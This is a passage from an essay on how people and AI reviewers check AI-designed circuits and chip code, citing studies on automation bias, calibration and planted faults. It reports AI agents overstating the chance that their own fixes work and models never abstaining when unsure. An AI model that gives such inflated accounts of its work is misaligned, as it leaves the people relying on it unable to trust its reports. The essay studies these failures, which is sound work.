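*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) shows how a longer test can reverse the result of a short one. Under human supervision, AI agents developed a simple processor into a much faster one. They tested some versions on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured to behave like a new design. One version had extra circuitry for predicting which instructions would come next. It needed fewer clock cycles than its predecessor in a simulation of ten rounds of a standard benchmark, but 9.98% more over 8,000 rounds on the FPGA.

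The agents then simulated the design round by round to find the cause. The new version was 2.62% faster up to round 237, and then became permanently slower. A circuit that controls whether memory reads wait for earlier writes had entered a state it could not leave. Clearing one stored value instead of setting it to 7 removed the abrupt slowdown. A test that checked only the processor's results could easily have missed the fault, because this circuit affects when the processor reads data, and a slow processor can still produce correct results.

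A full simulation gave the same cycle count as the FPGA, so the FPGA's advantage here was speed rather than realism. For the final design, simulating 8,000 rounds took 3.91 hours, while running them on the FPGA took 24.5 minutes, including the time to prepare the board. Developers who wait almost four hours for each result will be tempted to rely on the ten-round test.

Some properties take much longer to show up. The gardener could confirm that a battery lasts a year by waiting a year, but an engineer could estimate its life in an afternoon by measuring the average current and dividing the battery's capacity by it. A 220 milliamp-hour cell lasts about 8,800 hours, or a year, at 0.025 milliamps, but only four months at 0.075. Damage from damp is harder to predict, because an afternoon's measurements would not show that a board that works on the kitchen table in June may corrode in the greenhouse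 by February.

### Who chooses the property?

With a trusted checker, the delegator has to understand only what the checker has established, not how the design or proof works. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer can check. People still have to judge the roughly 26,000 lines that the proof rests on, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves.

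But 26,000 lines would still fill more than 500 pages, and judging them takes an expert in cryptography and processors, so Signal's users have to rely on such experts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with those choices, but the faults in this section support their argument. The recorder with 70 minutes of memory and the circuit that gives everyone permission could both pass a flawless check of the wrong requirement. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but is not much reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different guarantees.

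The verification gap therefore narrows to whether someone specified the right properties. A lay user can specify some of them. The gardener can require the sensor to last a year on one battery, reach the house by radio and survive the damp, but would not think to require that the supply stay above 2.5 volts while the radio transmits, or that the reset pin be released only after the supply is stable.

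An AI could propose these technical properties and explain each one in plain language. The gardener could then judge whether each one sounded reasonable, but not whether the list was complete. For example, the list could omit the requirement that the board survive a static shock when someone touches its USB socket on a dry day, and it would look just as convincing to the gardener.

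## Why do people miss errors in work they review?

A reviewer may miss a fault because they don't know enough to recognise it, as the gardener would with the missing relay diode. Others know enough but still overlook the fault, as the GigaShield's owner did with the pin numbering. More time or a better-organised review might have kept the owner from wasting a board, but more time would not help the gardener.

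### Reviewers who don't know what to look for

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested ten marketing and sales professionals under favourable conditions. None had professional experience in programming or data science. Each read eight AI analyses of sales data, explained in plain language with the code hidden. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before criticising it, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay.

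The participants caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could have led to bad decisions. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Only five of the ten noticed, although this takes no knowledge of statistics. Most also failed to notice that an analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays, although marketers know about seasonal demand. They were better at criticising what the AI had written than at noticing what it had left out, which suggests that a layperson would struggle to spot a missing diode.

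They could critique some of the technical content, since 72% of the 79 flaws they reported involved it. But they also raised groundless objections. One manager wanted more data for testing a model than for training it, which is the reverse of normal practice.

In a second survey, with 18 people, Virk and Liu set out the AI's method in clear steps. Eight of the nine participants who saw only these steps noticed the single price, compared with four of the nine who also saw two alternative methods for each step. The groups are small, but the results suggest that a clearer explanation can help a novice find a simple fault, while extra technical information may make the fault harder to notice.

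Virk and Liu had no experts for comparison, so their study can't show how much expertise would have helped. *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, compares programmers with different amounts of experience. Those with one year rated AI explanations of program faults higher on all five criteria than those with three years did. The less experienced group also rated the different models similarly. This fits the idea that experience makes people more critical, but the ratings don't show who would have caught a wrong explanation. Beginners may also give higher ratings because the explanations are more useful to them.

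People with some training in a field can still miss errors. Christian Kästner, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told LeadDev about an assignment in which students had to fix a security weakness in an AI agent. Their coding assistant proposed a two-phase confirmation protocol that sounded robust but didn't work. About 80% of the students lost points because they believed it would work.

Students do better when they know that a fault exists. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students in an introductory programming course. Whenever the AI wrote a correct program, the researchers' software tried to replace it with a version that had a small bug, such as a sorting loop that started in the wrong place. The students were more likely to edit the code directly after one of these planted bugs than after a failure caused by their own prompt,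 and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. But they could run tests that showed which case had failed, while the gardener gets no such warning before the board arrives.

Chip design has similar difficulties. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026), which describes the AI Hardware Design League, lists verification support among the things more novice teams will need to get from a first prompt to a verified chip. Encouraging people to check is probably easier than helping them judge accuracy. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying AI output, but fewer reported getting better at judging its accuracy.

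### Why neat work is convincing

A reviewer who can't judge a circuit can still see whether the drawing is neat. Neatness used to be some help, because a neat drawing took time and usually came from someone who knew the trade. Suppose 10 of every 100 hand-made designs are faulty, and 80% of the sound designs look neat but only 30% of the faulty ones do. Then 75 designs look neat, and three of those are faulty. A buyer who accepted only neat designs would cut the risk of getting a faulty one from 10% to 4% without knowing any electronics.

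If an AI makes every design look neat, the same buyer accepts all hundred and again faces a 10% risk. The chemical engineer Sean Moran complains in Process Industry Informer's *The Hidden Risks of Engineering Without Proper Checking* that even a bad design used to take effort, whereas an AI can very quickly produce one that looks good.

The AI's language has a similar effect. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, cites research showing that people find easily understood material more credible. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes experiments by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was badly wrong. The gardener may therefore trust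 an agent because it answers questions in a friendly way, whether or not its circuits are correct.

When people can't judge a design, the sensible response is to admit it and ask someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people do this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked difficult questions, chosen so that the AI's advice would be wrong, and always allowed participants to decline to answer. When AI advice was available, almost nobody declined. Participants with the advice answered correctly about a third as often as those without it, but were nearly twice as confident.

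The drop in accuracy is unsurprising because the researchers picked questions that the AI got wrong. For someone delegating work, it is more worrying that people almost stopped saying "I don't know", since a proper review often starts with that admission. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes made people say it more often, but still far less than without the AI. A gardener about to spend $200 has some incentive of this kind, but it may not be enough.

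### Reviewers who know enough and still miss the fault

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or weighing evidence against it. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's classic experiment (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999), people monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Those with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid failed to announce, and followed its wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted them.

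A circuit reviewer could make both kinds of mistake. They might not look at the space around an antenna because the design rule check reported no problem there, or they might replace a correct resistor because an AI flagged it as wrong.

Asking the AI to justify its answer does not reliably help people catch its errors. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations increased people's reliance on an AI whether or not it was right. Making people work on the problem before they saw the AI's answer reduced overreliance, but took more effort. An engineer could use this method by choosing a voltage regulator before looking at the AI's choice, but the gardener could not.

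Requiring people to review work doesn't guarantee that they check it carefully. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an AI system for literature reviews that requires human approval at set points. After using it briefly, 22 of 63 participants said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. They were describing their intentions, so the number who would actually approve unread work could be higher or lower.

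Attention also fades with time. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the British commissioned Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why airborne radar operators missed German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. *Beyond detection rate* explains that they detected fewer of these jumps as time went on. The tests lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive.

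Reviewing a schematic differs from a vigilance test such as Mackworth's clock, because the fault stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for reading X-rays. Mackworth's clock is more like watching an agent work for hours and approving its actions one by one.

People are more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare, even if it stays in view. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* credits Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues with the first study of it in visual cognition, after radiologists had raised the concern. Participants in that study searched simulated baggage for targets. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people were four times as likely to miss a target when it appeared in 1% of trials as when it appeared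 in 50%.

People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects and are quicker to answer that nothing is there. They also become less willing to report a target, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms.

Studies of radiologists and airport screeners have shown that training doesn't make people immune to the effect. It is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was mixing in bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

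The effect does not appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. The effect could be weaker in circuit review, because an engineer who spends an afternoon with the datasheets is less likely to answer too quickly than someone who sees hundreds of pictures in a row. It could also be stronger, because a circuit fault can take almost any form, while a baggage screener knows roughly what a knife looks like.

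### Can a better AI make the result worse?

If AI designs improve, reviewers will see fewer faults and may catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and the detection rate falls from 80% to 40% as a result. By the escaped-error formula, the share of all designs that reach the customer with an undetected fault still falls, from 2% (0.10 × 0.20) to 1.2% (0.02 × 0.60).

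In this case the customer couldn't have been worse off, because even without a review only 2% of the designs would be faulty. A smaller improvement in the AI could leave the customer worse off. If the error rate fell only to 5% and the detection rate still dropped to 40%, undetected errors would rise from 2% of designs to 3%.

| New error rate | Detection rate that keeps escaped errors at 2% |
|---|---|
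| 8% | 75% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 4% | 50% |
| 3% | 33% |
| 2% | 0% |

The baggage experiment suggests that such a reversal would be unusual. When targets became fifty times rarer, people were four times as likely to miss each one, so the number of missed targets per hundred bags still fell by a factor of 12.5. But this accounts only for the effect of rarity. If the AI stops making obvious mistakes first, the remaining faults will also be harder to see, and reviewers will catch an even smaller share of them.

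A lower error rate also weakens the case for paying a reviewer. In the first example, the reviewer used to find 80 faults in every 1,000 designs and now finds 8. With the $30,000 respin and $1,500 review used earlier, each review would now prevent an average loss of only $240. If a company stopped reviewing for that reason, 2% of its designs would fail, the same share as before the AI improved, but it would save the cost of the reviews.

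The total number of failures can rise even as the rate falls. At a rate of 1.2%, a company would have more escaped errors than before if it ordered more than 167 designs for every 100 it used to order. That is quite plausible when AI makes designs cheap.

### The verification burden

Feigh uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental energy people spend deciding whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. She traces the idea to David Woods, a cognitive engineer who in 1985 described a double bind in which an automated system makes the decisions in practice but a person remains responsible for them.

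Reviewing is hard partly because there is no obvious point at which to stop. Someone who draws a circuit can usually tell when it is finished, but a reviewer doesn't know whether there is a fault, where it might be or what it would look like. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) adds that reviewing a 200-line script can take more concentration than writing it, because the reader has to reconstruct the writer's reasoning before judging it.

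Finding a fault creates more work, since someone has to correct the design and check it again. Feigh cites research showing that people are less likely to fix a mistake they have found if the correction takes more effort. If a reviewer notices late that an antenna is poorly placed, and moving it means rerouting half the board, they have a reason to decide that the placement is probably good enough. If the reviewer finds nothing, the review can feel pointless, and after enough clean designs people tend to become less careful.

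People also misjudge how much time checking takes. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown may have disappeared, but a manager who asks staff whether AI saves time may still get the same wrong answer.

The burden of checking also depends on the field. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) considers it lighter in software engineering, where automated tests do much of the checking. Less of the checking is automated for circuit boards.

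Surveys suggest that many people check only some of the time. Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). It found that 96% do not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verify it before committing it (adding it to the project's shared record). Of those surveyed, 38% said that reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's.

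Sonar sells code-checking software, and its report includes a chapter that promotes the product. The gap between the 96% who don't fully trust AI-generated code and the 48% who always check it is also less alarming than it looks. The 96% includes people with only slight doubts, and a programmer who tests everything except throwaway scripts would count among the 52% who don't always check. However, people may exaggerate their own diligence, and the survey doesn't measure how well they check.

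Results for the general public are similar. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked at least some of the time. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. These findings are compatible because the same person may check at some times and not at others.

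The person who skips a check may not be the one who suffers the consequences. In Huang and colleagues' model, the quality of work can fall after a firm introduces AI, even if each worker sensibly weighs the effort of checking, because the worker's interests differ from the firm's. HKU's *The Verification Shift* (2026) points out that reviewers rewarded mainly for speed will tend to approve whatever they see. *AI Debt* notes that the consequences of poor checking often fall on whoever receives the work. For example, a freelancer who passes an unchecked AI design to the gardener saves an afternoon but leaves the gardener with boards that don't work.

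### Was human checking any better before AI?

Engineers missed plenty of faults in each other's work before AI designed anything. Moran, who has thirty years of experience, says he has rarely seen the correct level of checking in recent years. He describes builders working from unchecked calculations, and senior engineers signing off calculations they had clearly not examined. People often call him in because a design has failed, so he sees an unusually bad selection of work. But Quilter estimates that only about one board in ten works in its first version, whoever designs it, which also suggests that faults regularly get past professional reviewers.

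An AI design with an unnoticed fault is therefore not necessarily worse than what a hurried engineer would have given the customer. A human designer chose the unsuitable level shifters on the first GigaShield.

Some argue that reviewers miss errors because they check carelessly or in a hurry, and that trained people with enough time and a checklist do much better. Software engineering has long provided evidence for this. *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976), by Michael Fagan of IBM, described inspections in which a small team with assigned roles went through a program at a controlled pace, looking for known types of error. These inspections found most of the errors before testing began. Engineers at Samsung and Quilter also caught problems in the AI's work on their hardware projects.

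A checklist helps with fading attention because it reminds an engineer to check the reset pin as carefully on the fortieth design as on the first. But it covers only the items someone thought to include, and a novice can't use most of them. For example, "Check that the reset pin has the correct polarity" helps only someone who can find the polarity in the datasheet.

Moran concludes that only people who don't need AI design tools should use them, since nobody else can check the results. That seems too strict for a $200 greenhouse sensor that can fail harmlessly, but it is more reasonable for a sewage works, the kind of plant Moran designs.

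### Who will do the checking?

If the user can't check the design, someone else has to, and good reviewers are scarce. Moran says too few people know how to design things well enough to check them. HKU calls experienced employees with proven judgement a firm's most limited resource, and warns that the cost of their time tempts firms to hand the review to juniors or reduce it to clicking a button.

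A heavy reviewing load may also lead experts to resign. Tate and Yang (2026) warn in *'Like drinking from a firehose'* that firms may then replace them with junior colleagues who trust AI-generated content more and approve it quickly. More faults would get through, even though a human had reviewed every piece of work.

AI may also reduce the supply of future reviewers. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* describes an MIT study that found that people learn to verify work through experience, and that AI is taking over the entry-level jobs that provide that experience. The economist Christian Catalini calls this the "missing junior loop". Poznań University of Economics and Business' *When we cannot keep up with verification* reports that employment among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%.

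That figure covers many occupations, so it is weak evidence of how many circuit reviewers there will be in ten years. Junior engineers who keep their jobs may also get less practice. For instance, building the USB models by hand would have taught Samsung's second-year engineer a lot about how such a model can go wrong.

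## Can an AI find the errors, its own or another's?

An AI could review designs when human reviewers are in short supply. The gardener could ask the agent that designed the sensor how confident it is, or give the files to another AI and ask what is wrong with them. AI reviewers are very good at finding faults in short pieces of chip code, but agents have been poor at judging whether their own longer tasks succeeded. Nearly all the published evidence on AI review of circuit boards comes from companies that sell AI reviewers.

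### Does a model's confidence predict its mistakes?

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the designs it rates 80% likely to work, about 80% should work. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its band.

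Calibration alone won't help the gardener much. A system that gets ninety designs in a hundred right and rates all hundred 90% likely to work is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which ten are bad. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

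In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent write a fix for each of 100 software problems. Another agent built on the same model then inspected each fix and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
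| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

A user who knows a model's record can correct for its overconfidence by lowering its estimates. Rescaling GPT's estimates cut their calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The low AUROC is harder to fix, because rescaling leaves the estimates in the same order, and that order was almost no help in identifying the bad fixes.

The models predicted success slightly better when they saw only the task and the existing code, before anyone had written a fix. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only 100 tasks, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible fix raises an AI reviewer's confidence. In one case, an agent put the chance of success at 45% because the fix depended on an exact name that it couldn't look up. An agent that saw the finished fix estimated 82%, but the fix failed.

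Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the fix was correct, reduced the overconfidence. The share of failed fixes rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT, however, the estimates for good and bad fixes fell by almost the same amount, so the instruction made the model no better at telling them apart.

Confidence was far more informative in web research. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open-weight models on difficult research questions, and the models' final confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through a run, none of the signals they compared scored above 0.60. Agents often change their approach, and did so explicitly in 87% of runs on one set of questions, so a doubt halfway through may concern an approach that the agent later drops. In these experiments, restarting runs that ended with low confidence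 worked better than intervening midway.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference between 0.85 and a near coin toss. An agent that finds a web page matching every clue has good evidence for its answer, whereas a software fix can look complete and still fail. The gardener's board is more like the software fix, since nothing in the design files confirms that it will work. Newer models may judge their work better than those in these studies, but a delegator would need evidence of that before relying on it.

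Developers can train a model to report its chances of success honestly. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent at each step according to 1 − (c − Y)², where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 if the whole job succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 70%, stating 0.7 loses 0.21 of a point on average, while stating 1.0 loses 0.30. In a text-based game of household tasks, training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12.

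The trained agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was less able to tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one. That would still be useful to the gardener, because a warning that the system can't design boards with radios would come before the gardener paid for anything. The agent would not help much in choosing among five designs for the same board.

A system can also abstain, declining to answer when it is too unsure. The right threshold depends on the costs. If a failed order costs $200 and an engineer would settle the question for $50, the gardener should ask the engineer whenever the chance of failure exceeds 25%. If the system reported a 77% chance of success, the chance of failure would be slightly below that threshold, and the gardener would place the order. But if the system's real success rate were 22%, as Gemini 3 Pro's was on the software tasks, most of the boards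 the gardener ordered would fail.

Allowing models to abstain may not be enough to make them do so. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked twelve models whether short pieces of chip code met their specifications, and told them that they could abstain if the evidence was insufficient. The published counts imply that no model abstained in any of the 2,736 judgements in the main test, although the weakest was wrong a third of the time. Google's Gemma 4 reported full confidence on 224 of 228 pieces of code and misjudged 48. Models that reasoned at length before answering were much better calibrated, and Claude Haiku 5.5's confidence was about seven points lower than its accuracy.

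### How an AI reviewer works through a schematic

Dumont and colleagues describe how DRCY, the AllSpice tool, carries out a separate AI review. Software first converts the schematic into a structured list of components, pins and connections. An agent then divides the components into functional groups, because giving the model a whole page at once would dilute its attention. It groups a voltage regulator, for example, with its feedback resistors and the capacitors that steady its supply.

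The system next looks for each component's datasheet in a distributor's catalogue or the customer's own library. One agent picks out the pages with pin descriptions, electrical limits and recommended circuits, and another condenses them. A critic agent then scores the condensed version out of ten. Pin functions carry 40% of the weight, component features 25%, application information 20% and typical circuits 15%. If the score is too low, the system tries another source, for up to five attempts, and keeps the best version.

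A weighted score can hide a serious gap. A condensed datasheet that earned 9 for features, 8 for application information, 8 for typical circuits and only 4 for pins would score 6.65 overall. If the operator had set the pass mark at 6, the review would go ahead with a poor description of the pins. The headings also mostly concern how much information the condensed version contains, so a full pin table for a slightly different part might score well.

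Several review agents then examine each group in parallel. Each one gets the schematic, the condensed datasheets and a checklist, and judges the components pin by pin. Another agent reconciles their reports. It gives more weight to findings that several reviews share, checks a finding from a single review against the schematic and datasheets before including it, and re-examines findings that contradict each other. A final agent merges findings with a common cause, so that two swapped pins produce one comment instead of several. Reviewing a ten-page schematic with 50 to 100 different components takes less than 20 minutes.

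Running several reviews protects against a random slip in one of them, but less so against an error in the condensed datasheet, because every reviewer and the reconciling agent work from the same copy. If that copy omits that a chip resets when its reset pin is low, all the reviews may miss a reset pin wired to ground. The system stores condensed datasheets for seven days, so the omission can affect other designs that use the chip.

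Dumont and colleagues work for the company that sells DRCY, and they publish neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. They report that several large companies use the tool, which suggests that engineers find it helpful but doesn't show how many faults it misses. AllSpice acknowledges in *Using AI in schematic design reviews* that the tool still raises false alarms, leaves the final decision to engineers, and does not fully analyse board layouts. The last of these limits would make it the wrong tool for finding Frazelle's backward sockets.

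### How often are AI reviewers right?

No independent test of AI schematic review seems to exist as of early December 2026. The nearest thing is a public challenge from comma.ai, which designed a tester for cable harnesses and deliberately put bugs in its schematic, layout and firmware. Ur Rehman, an engineering manager at Diode Computers, reports that Diode's AI reviewer found 22 bugs after a few prompts and won the $1,000 prize.

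That is an impressive result on a complete board designed by another company. But Ur Rehman doesn't say how many bugs comma.ai planted or how many false alarms the reviewer raised. A screenshot in the same post also shows 24 findings instead of 22. Finding 22 bugs would be a detection rate of 88% if comma.ai planted 25, but only 55% if it planted 40.

Mahmud measured both kinds of error, though only on chip code. The test has 114 designs, each with a specification, a correct version and a faulty version. Most of the faulty versions contain real mistakes made by AI code generators. Each model is given one version at a time and judges it without running it. The table shows five of the twelve models tested. Its last two columns apply their results to work in which 10% of modules are faulty.

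| Reviewer | Faulty modules accepted | Sound modules rejected | Faulty share of accepted work | Chance that a rejected module is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% | 0% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 0.5% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 0.5% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 4.7% | 17% |

All of these models except Llama would leave very few faults in the work they accept. They differ mainly in how much good work they reject. A module that GPT-4.1 rejects is still 84% likely to be sound. The usual reasons for a false rejection were a misapplied rule of the programming language, a requirement that the specification didn't contain, or an objection to unfamiliar but legal code. An engineer could dismiss many of these objections quickly, but the gardener would have no grounds for doing so.

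False alarms also accumulate over a large design. If a chip has fifty correct modules and Claude Haiku 5.5 has an independent 1.8% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 59%. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, at least one false alarm is almost certain.

The modules were only 6 to 134 lines long, and most came from a public collection that the models may have seen in training. Errors in a large, unpublished design would probably be harder to find. But the test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, and in practice an AI reviewer could run a simulation to check a suspected error.

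A reviewer can also reject a faulty design for the wrong reason. Reviewers identified the real fault in 94% of the correct rejections, but the weaker ones did so less often. Two OpenAI models rejected a module with a faulty reset but blamed valid code and never mentioned the reset. If a gardener sent that explanation back to the design agent, the agent might rewrite the valid code and leave the faulty reset unchanged.

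GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when Mahmud asked it to trace the signals step by step and give its reasoning before the verdict. The same instruction did not help if the verdict still came first. In one such answer, Gemma 4 declared a module correct, then worked through the logic and concluded that it was faulty. When GPT-4.1 reasoned first, it rejected fewer correct modules (19%, down from 59%) but accepted more faulty ones (8.8%, up from 1.8%). If 10% of modules were faulty, the faulty share of those it accepted would rise from 0.5% to 1.2%.

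AI models can diagnose a fault more easily when a test has already exposed it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM-based Root Cause Analysis of Hardware Design Failures*, gave models the code and error messages for 34 hardware bugs and asked for the cause. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 100%, but a bug counted as solved if at least one of the model's five explanations was right, and a user who cannot check the design could not tell which one.

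### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Adding a second reviewer can reduce the number of missed faults. If each reviewer misses 30% of faults and their misses are independent, both will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But some faults may be invisible to both, perhaps because the reviewers learned from the same material or read the same wrong datasheet.

Suppose 15% of faults are invisible in this way. To miss 30% overall, each reviewer must also miss a share x of the other 85%:

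0.15 + 0.85x = 0.30

This gives an x of about 0.176. Together, the reviewers miss 0.15 + 0.85x², or about 18% of faults, twice the figure for independent reviewers. The table extends the calculation and also assumes that each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound designs, independently of the others, and that one objection is enough to reject a design.

| Number of reviewers | Faults missed if independent | Faults missed with a 15% shared blind spot | Sound designs rejected |
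|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15.5% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15.0% | 23% |

More reviewers of the same kind cannot bring the share of missed faults below 15%, and each one adds false alarms. In this example, the third reviewer finds only about two more faults in every hundred.

Repeated reviews by one model immediately approach this limit. Mahmud had each of three models judge every module five times, with some randomness in the answers. A model's five verdicts all agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules, and a majority vote was no more accurate than a single answer. DRCY's parallel reviews may benefit more, since a list of findings about many pins can vary more than a yes-or-no verdict.

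Different models can also make the same mistakes. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict success before starting work, all three made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were right. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, so nearly all the agreements must have been predictions of success. When told to look for bugs, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were right. In both cases, a gardener who took agreement among the three models as confirmation would usually have been wrong.

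The chip-code results are more encouraging. Claude Haiku 5.5 misjudged 6 of the 228 modules and Gemini 3.1 Pro misjudged 7. If their errors were independent, they would share about 0.2 on average, but they shared two. One was a module that all twelve models rejected because its specification didn't match the supposedly correct design. The other was a faulty module that both accepted. With so few errors, this is only weak evidence that the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

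Even so, using both models would have helped. Haiku on its own accepted four faulty modules and rejected two sound ones. Rejecting every module that either model objected to would have reduced the faulty modules accepted to one, but increased the sound modules rejected to seven. The two models disagreed on nine modules, and Mahmud suggests settling such cases by simulation. They agreed on the other 219 and were wrong on less than 1% of them. For short modules like these, disagreement between two good models can therefore signal doubt that a single model often fails to signal.

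It is less clear whether the model that reviews a design should come from a different developer than the model that produced it. A reviewer built on the same model may misread a datasheet in the same way. But in Kaddour and colleagues' comparison, GPT rated its own fixes 23 points higher than another model's, while Gemini rated GPT's fixes 19 points higher than its own. All the ratings were too high, whichever model had written the fix.

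### Testing a checker with planted faults

A delegator can learn how good a checker is if someone plants known faults in a design and counts how many the checker finds. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, set up a careful test of this kind for AI-written verification plans. The models had to list inputs for a chip design and the expected outputs, and software would turn each list into a testbench.

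The researchers used 31 designs. Each had a known-good version and four faulty versions that the models never saw, with security weaknesses such as a missing permission check. A testbench's results on the faulty versions counted only if it passed the good one, because a testbench that rejected everything would otherwise get full marks for detection. The researchers also confirmed that every planted fault changed the design's behaviour, that permitted inputs could reveal it, and that no two faults in a design were equivalent.

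The study nevertheless produced no detection rate for AI. The models' provider accepted 1,857 of 1,860 responses as properly formatted, but only nine met the rules of the software that had to run them. That software enforced a rule about resets that the researchers had left out of the instructions, and even their own sample response broke it. The same problem kept them from counting the faults missed by testbenches that ran at least 90% of the code's lines, as they had planned. The researchers reported the failure and drew no conclusions from the nine valid responses.

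A simple test generator without AI caught 36 of the 124 planted faults with 32 test steps, 75 with 64, and 78 with 128. Going from 64 to 128 steps found only three more faults, so catching most of the remaining 46 probably required different inputs or a different idea of what to look for. A user who judged the checker by the number of test steps would have expected the longest test to catch many more faults.

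Tests that use only artificial faults can also make AI reviewers look more reliable than they are. For 42 of his designs, Mahmud had both a real AI mistake and an artificial fault, such as a swapped operator. The twelve models together missed 28 of 504 real faults (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). Errors in the answer key can make reviewers look less reliable than they are. Six modules labelled faulty in the original collection were actually sound, and they accounted for half of all the faults that the models appeared to miss.

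A perfect score on a few planted faults is weak evidence, as is a short run of working boards. A reviewer that finds all five planted faults could still miss up to 45% of such faults, by the same 95% limit as before. The test also needs sound designs, to measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

The gardener couldn't invent realistic faults, but could use real ones from open-hardware projects, which sometimes publish a board, discover a fault, and publish a corrected version. The gardener could give an AI reviewer each version in a separate conversation, without mentioning the fault. A useful reviewer should find the fault in the old version and not report it in the new one. One success would prove little, partly because the reviewer might know the project from training or find its history online. But the gardener shouldn't rely on a reviewer that raises the same objection to both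 versions.

### What can a delegator do with a finding?

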